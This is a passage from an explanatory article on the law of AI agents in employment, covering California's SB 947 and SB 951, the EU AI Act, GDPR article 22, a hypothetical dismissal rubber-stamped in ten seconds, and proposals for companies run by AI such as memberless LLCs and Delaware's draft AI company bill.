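No one has to be a director to dismiss a worker, so company law alone would let a company leave the decision to software. California has now restricted this. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. The text, in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), bars employers from relying "solely" on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss an employee. An employer that relies "primarily" on such a system has to do four things:

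1. Direct a person to corroborate the decision, using the data behind the system's output or other evidence, such as personnel files or witness interviews.
2. Discard the output if the reviewer can't corroborate it, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.
3. Tell the employee in a separate written notice that the system was the primary basis for the decision, that a person corroborated it, and whom to contact.
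4. Describe the employee's own data that the system used, if the employee asks.

National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives an example in which software reads timecards and flags a worker as chronically absent. A human reviewer checks the worker's file and finds that the absences were protected leave, so the employer can't use the software's finding.

TechRadar's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* reports that reviewers must bring their own evidence, but the statute also accepts the data the system used. This is a weakness because, if the timecards are wrong, a reviewer who rereads them may repeat the software's mistake.

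The law covers any system based on machine learning, statistics or AI whose scores, classifications or recommendations are used to assist or replace human judgement and materially affect people. An agent team that recommends dismissals would almost certainly qualify. The law doesn't cover hiring or independent contractors. A broader bill, which Newsom vetoed in 2025, covered both, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. HR Dive reported that he objected to its "unfocused notification requirements". Under the new law, Luna could still choose Andon Market's staff, but any dismissal based primarily on its recommendation would need a human check like the one Andon Labs carried out.

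Enforcement is less certain. The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can act against employers, but the civil penalty is $500 a violation, which is little for a large company. Prosecutors can also seek punitive damages. National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* points out that the act gives workers no direct right to sue, though they may try to use another California statute that lets them enforce the labour code.

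They also read the act as placing the burden of proof on the employer once someone shows that it used an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. The act's wording is "disciplinary or deactivation decision". "Deactivation" usually means cutting a gig worker off from an app, and the word appears to be left over from an earlier draft that covered such workers. A court would probably read it to include dismissal, but an employer could argue otherwise.

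From January 2027, a separate law, SB 951, will require notices of mass layoffs caused by AI to include more detail. It builds on rules for workplaces with at least 75 people. The first company Skyfall planned to buy was to have no more than five workers, so Skyfall could replace the whole staff without reaching that threshold.

### The European rules

The EU's AI Act covers more employment decisions than California's law. It classes AI systems as high-risk if they are intended to recruit workers, decide on promotion or dismissal, allocate tasks according to people's behaviour or traits, or monitor their performance. The main duties for these systems were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027.

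Article 14 requires developers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. The overseers must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to the risk of trusting it too much, reject or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires the employer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to inform workers before using the system.

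A company that builds its own agent team may have both sets of duties. If it adapts a general-purpose agent to decide on dismissals, article 25 can make it the system's provider, responsible for the design. Fines for breaching these duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower cap for small companies.

European employers are still not free to automate dismissals during the postponement. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that significantly affect them and are based solely on automated processing. There are exceptions, such as decisions necessary for a contract, but even then the worker can usually ask for a person to intervene. Under European regulators' guidance, that person must have the authority to change the decision and must consider the relevant data.

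### A dismissal approved in ten seconds

Suppose a company uses the same agent team at its warehouses in California and France. At each warehouse, an attendance agent finds that one worker arrived late nine times in two months. A staffing agent compares the count with the handbook, and a coordinating agent sends the manager a paragraph recommending dismissal. The manager clicks "approve" ten seconds later. Four of the late arrivals were on mornings when the worker had protected leave, but the attendance agent never checked the leave records.

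| Law | Applies from | Is the approval enough? | What is unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company law in Delaware or the UK | Now | Yes, if the manager has authority to dismiss staff | Whether many such approvals could show that the board had failed in its oversight |
| California's SB 947 | 1 July 2027 | Probably not, because the manager corroborated nothing | What "primarily" means, and how thorough the check must be |
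| GDPR, article 22 | Now | Probably not, if the approval was only a formality | How much human involvement takes a decision outside the article |
| EU AI Act, articles 14 and 26 | 2 December 2027 | Possibly, if the design and the manager's training were adequate | Whether these duties are broken when a capable overseer doesn't look at the evidence |

In California the company could argue that it didn't rely "solely" on the agents, because a manager could have refused. A court might not need to decide this, because an employer that relied primarily on the agents must still have a person corroborate the decision. The manager could not have checked nine late arrivals against the records in ten seconds.

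The company's best defence is that the manager already knew the worker. If she had watched him arrive late for weeks and warned him twice, she might have needed only a moment to agree, and her own knowledge might have been the primary basis for the dismissal. The company would want her notes from those weeks to support this, because an approval log alone would count against it.

In France, the company could argue that it had met articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act if the software displayed all the records, warned against trusting it too much and let the manager refuse, and if she had been properly trained. It could argue this even if she used none of these features when she approved the dismissal. A regulator might reply that oversight isn't effective if managers routinely approve everything, but it would probably need evidence from more than one dismissal. GDPR is the greater risk to the company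 because it applies to the individual decision. French employment law would also require a genuine and serious reason for the dismissal, whoever decided on it.

The software could keep the approval button locked until the manager had opened the timecards and leave records and written down her reason. A minimum reading time wouldn't solve the problem, because she could leave the page open without reading it. Checking the records and writing the reason might take 15 minutes. A company that dismisses ten people a year would spend two and a half hours on it, which is little time given that ten people's jobs are at stake.

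### Companies without human members

Some proposals would remove people from the company itself. In 2014 the American legal scholar Shawn Bayern described how someone might do this with an LLC. The founder would write an agreement committing the LLC to act as a program decided, put the program's assets into the LLC and then withdraw, leaving it with no members. The software still wouldn't be a legal person, but it would control one that could own property and sign contracts. The main legal obstacle is that many states dissolve an LLC that has had no members for a set period, often 90 days. Bayern argued that an agreement could avoid this under some statutes, but other scholars dispute that reading.

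Delaware is considering a more direct route, a new legal form called the Artificial Intelligence Company. TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run* describes a draft bill that would test the idea for 30 months in a regulatory sandbox, a trial under special rules. An AI agent would make the decisions in any lawful business except banking. The company could sue and be sued, but unlike Bayern's LLC, it would still need one human.

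Supporters want legal certainty, and some think businesses will go overseas if no American state offers it. The investor Mark Cuban has urged governors to let people incorporate with an AI agent, arguing that the first state to do so would profit. A recognised company would also give customers a named defendant with its own assets, which they wouldn't get from a program running on an unknown person's server.

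The main objection is that those assets may be too small to cover the damage. Suppose an investor puts $10,000 into an AI company, and its agents cause $500,000 of damage. The victims can win their case and still lose $490,000. Limited liability already protects shareholders of ordinary companies in this way, but victims can sometimes also sue a director or employee who personally committed the wrong. If software made the decision, there may be no such person. Andrew Baker, a law professor at the University of California, expects the bill to create "an overly generous liability shield" without a good policy reason. James Comer, who chairs the House Oversight Committee, has written to Delaware's governor with a similar concern.

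A company run by AI is also hard to punish. A court can fine or dissolve the company, but it can't imprison the software or ban it from running another one, and the software's owner could copy it into a new company the same day. Lynn LoPucki, another American legal scholar, warned in 2018 that this would make such companies useful to criminals. He also doubted that a single state could keep them out, because a company can register in one place and trade in another.

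Lawmakers could meet part of the objection by requiring insurance, a minimum amount of capital, or a human guarantor who pays what the company can't. An insurer would have reason to inspect the agents and charge more for risky ones. But these conditions would make the form much less appealing to anyone who wanted it to avoid liability, and a business with honest reasons for using agents can start without it. Skyfall is already running three companies with agents under existing law, with people who can be sued if something goes wrong.
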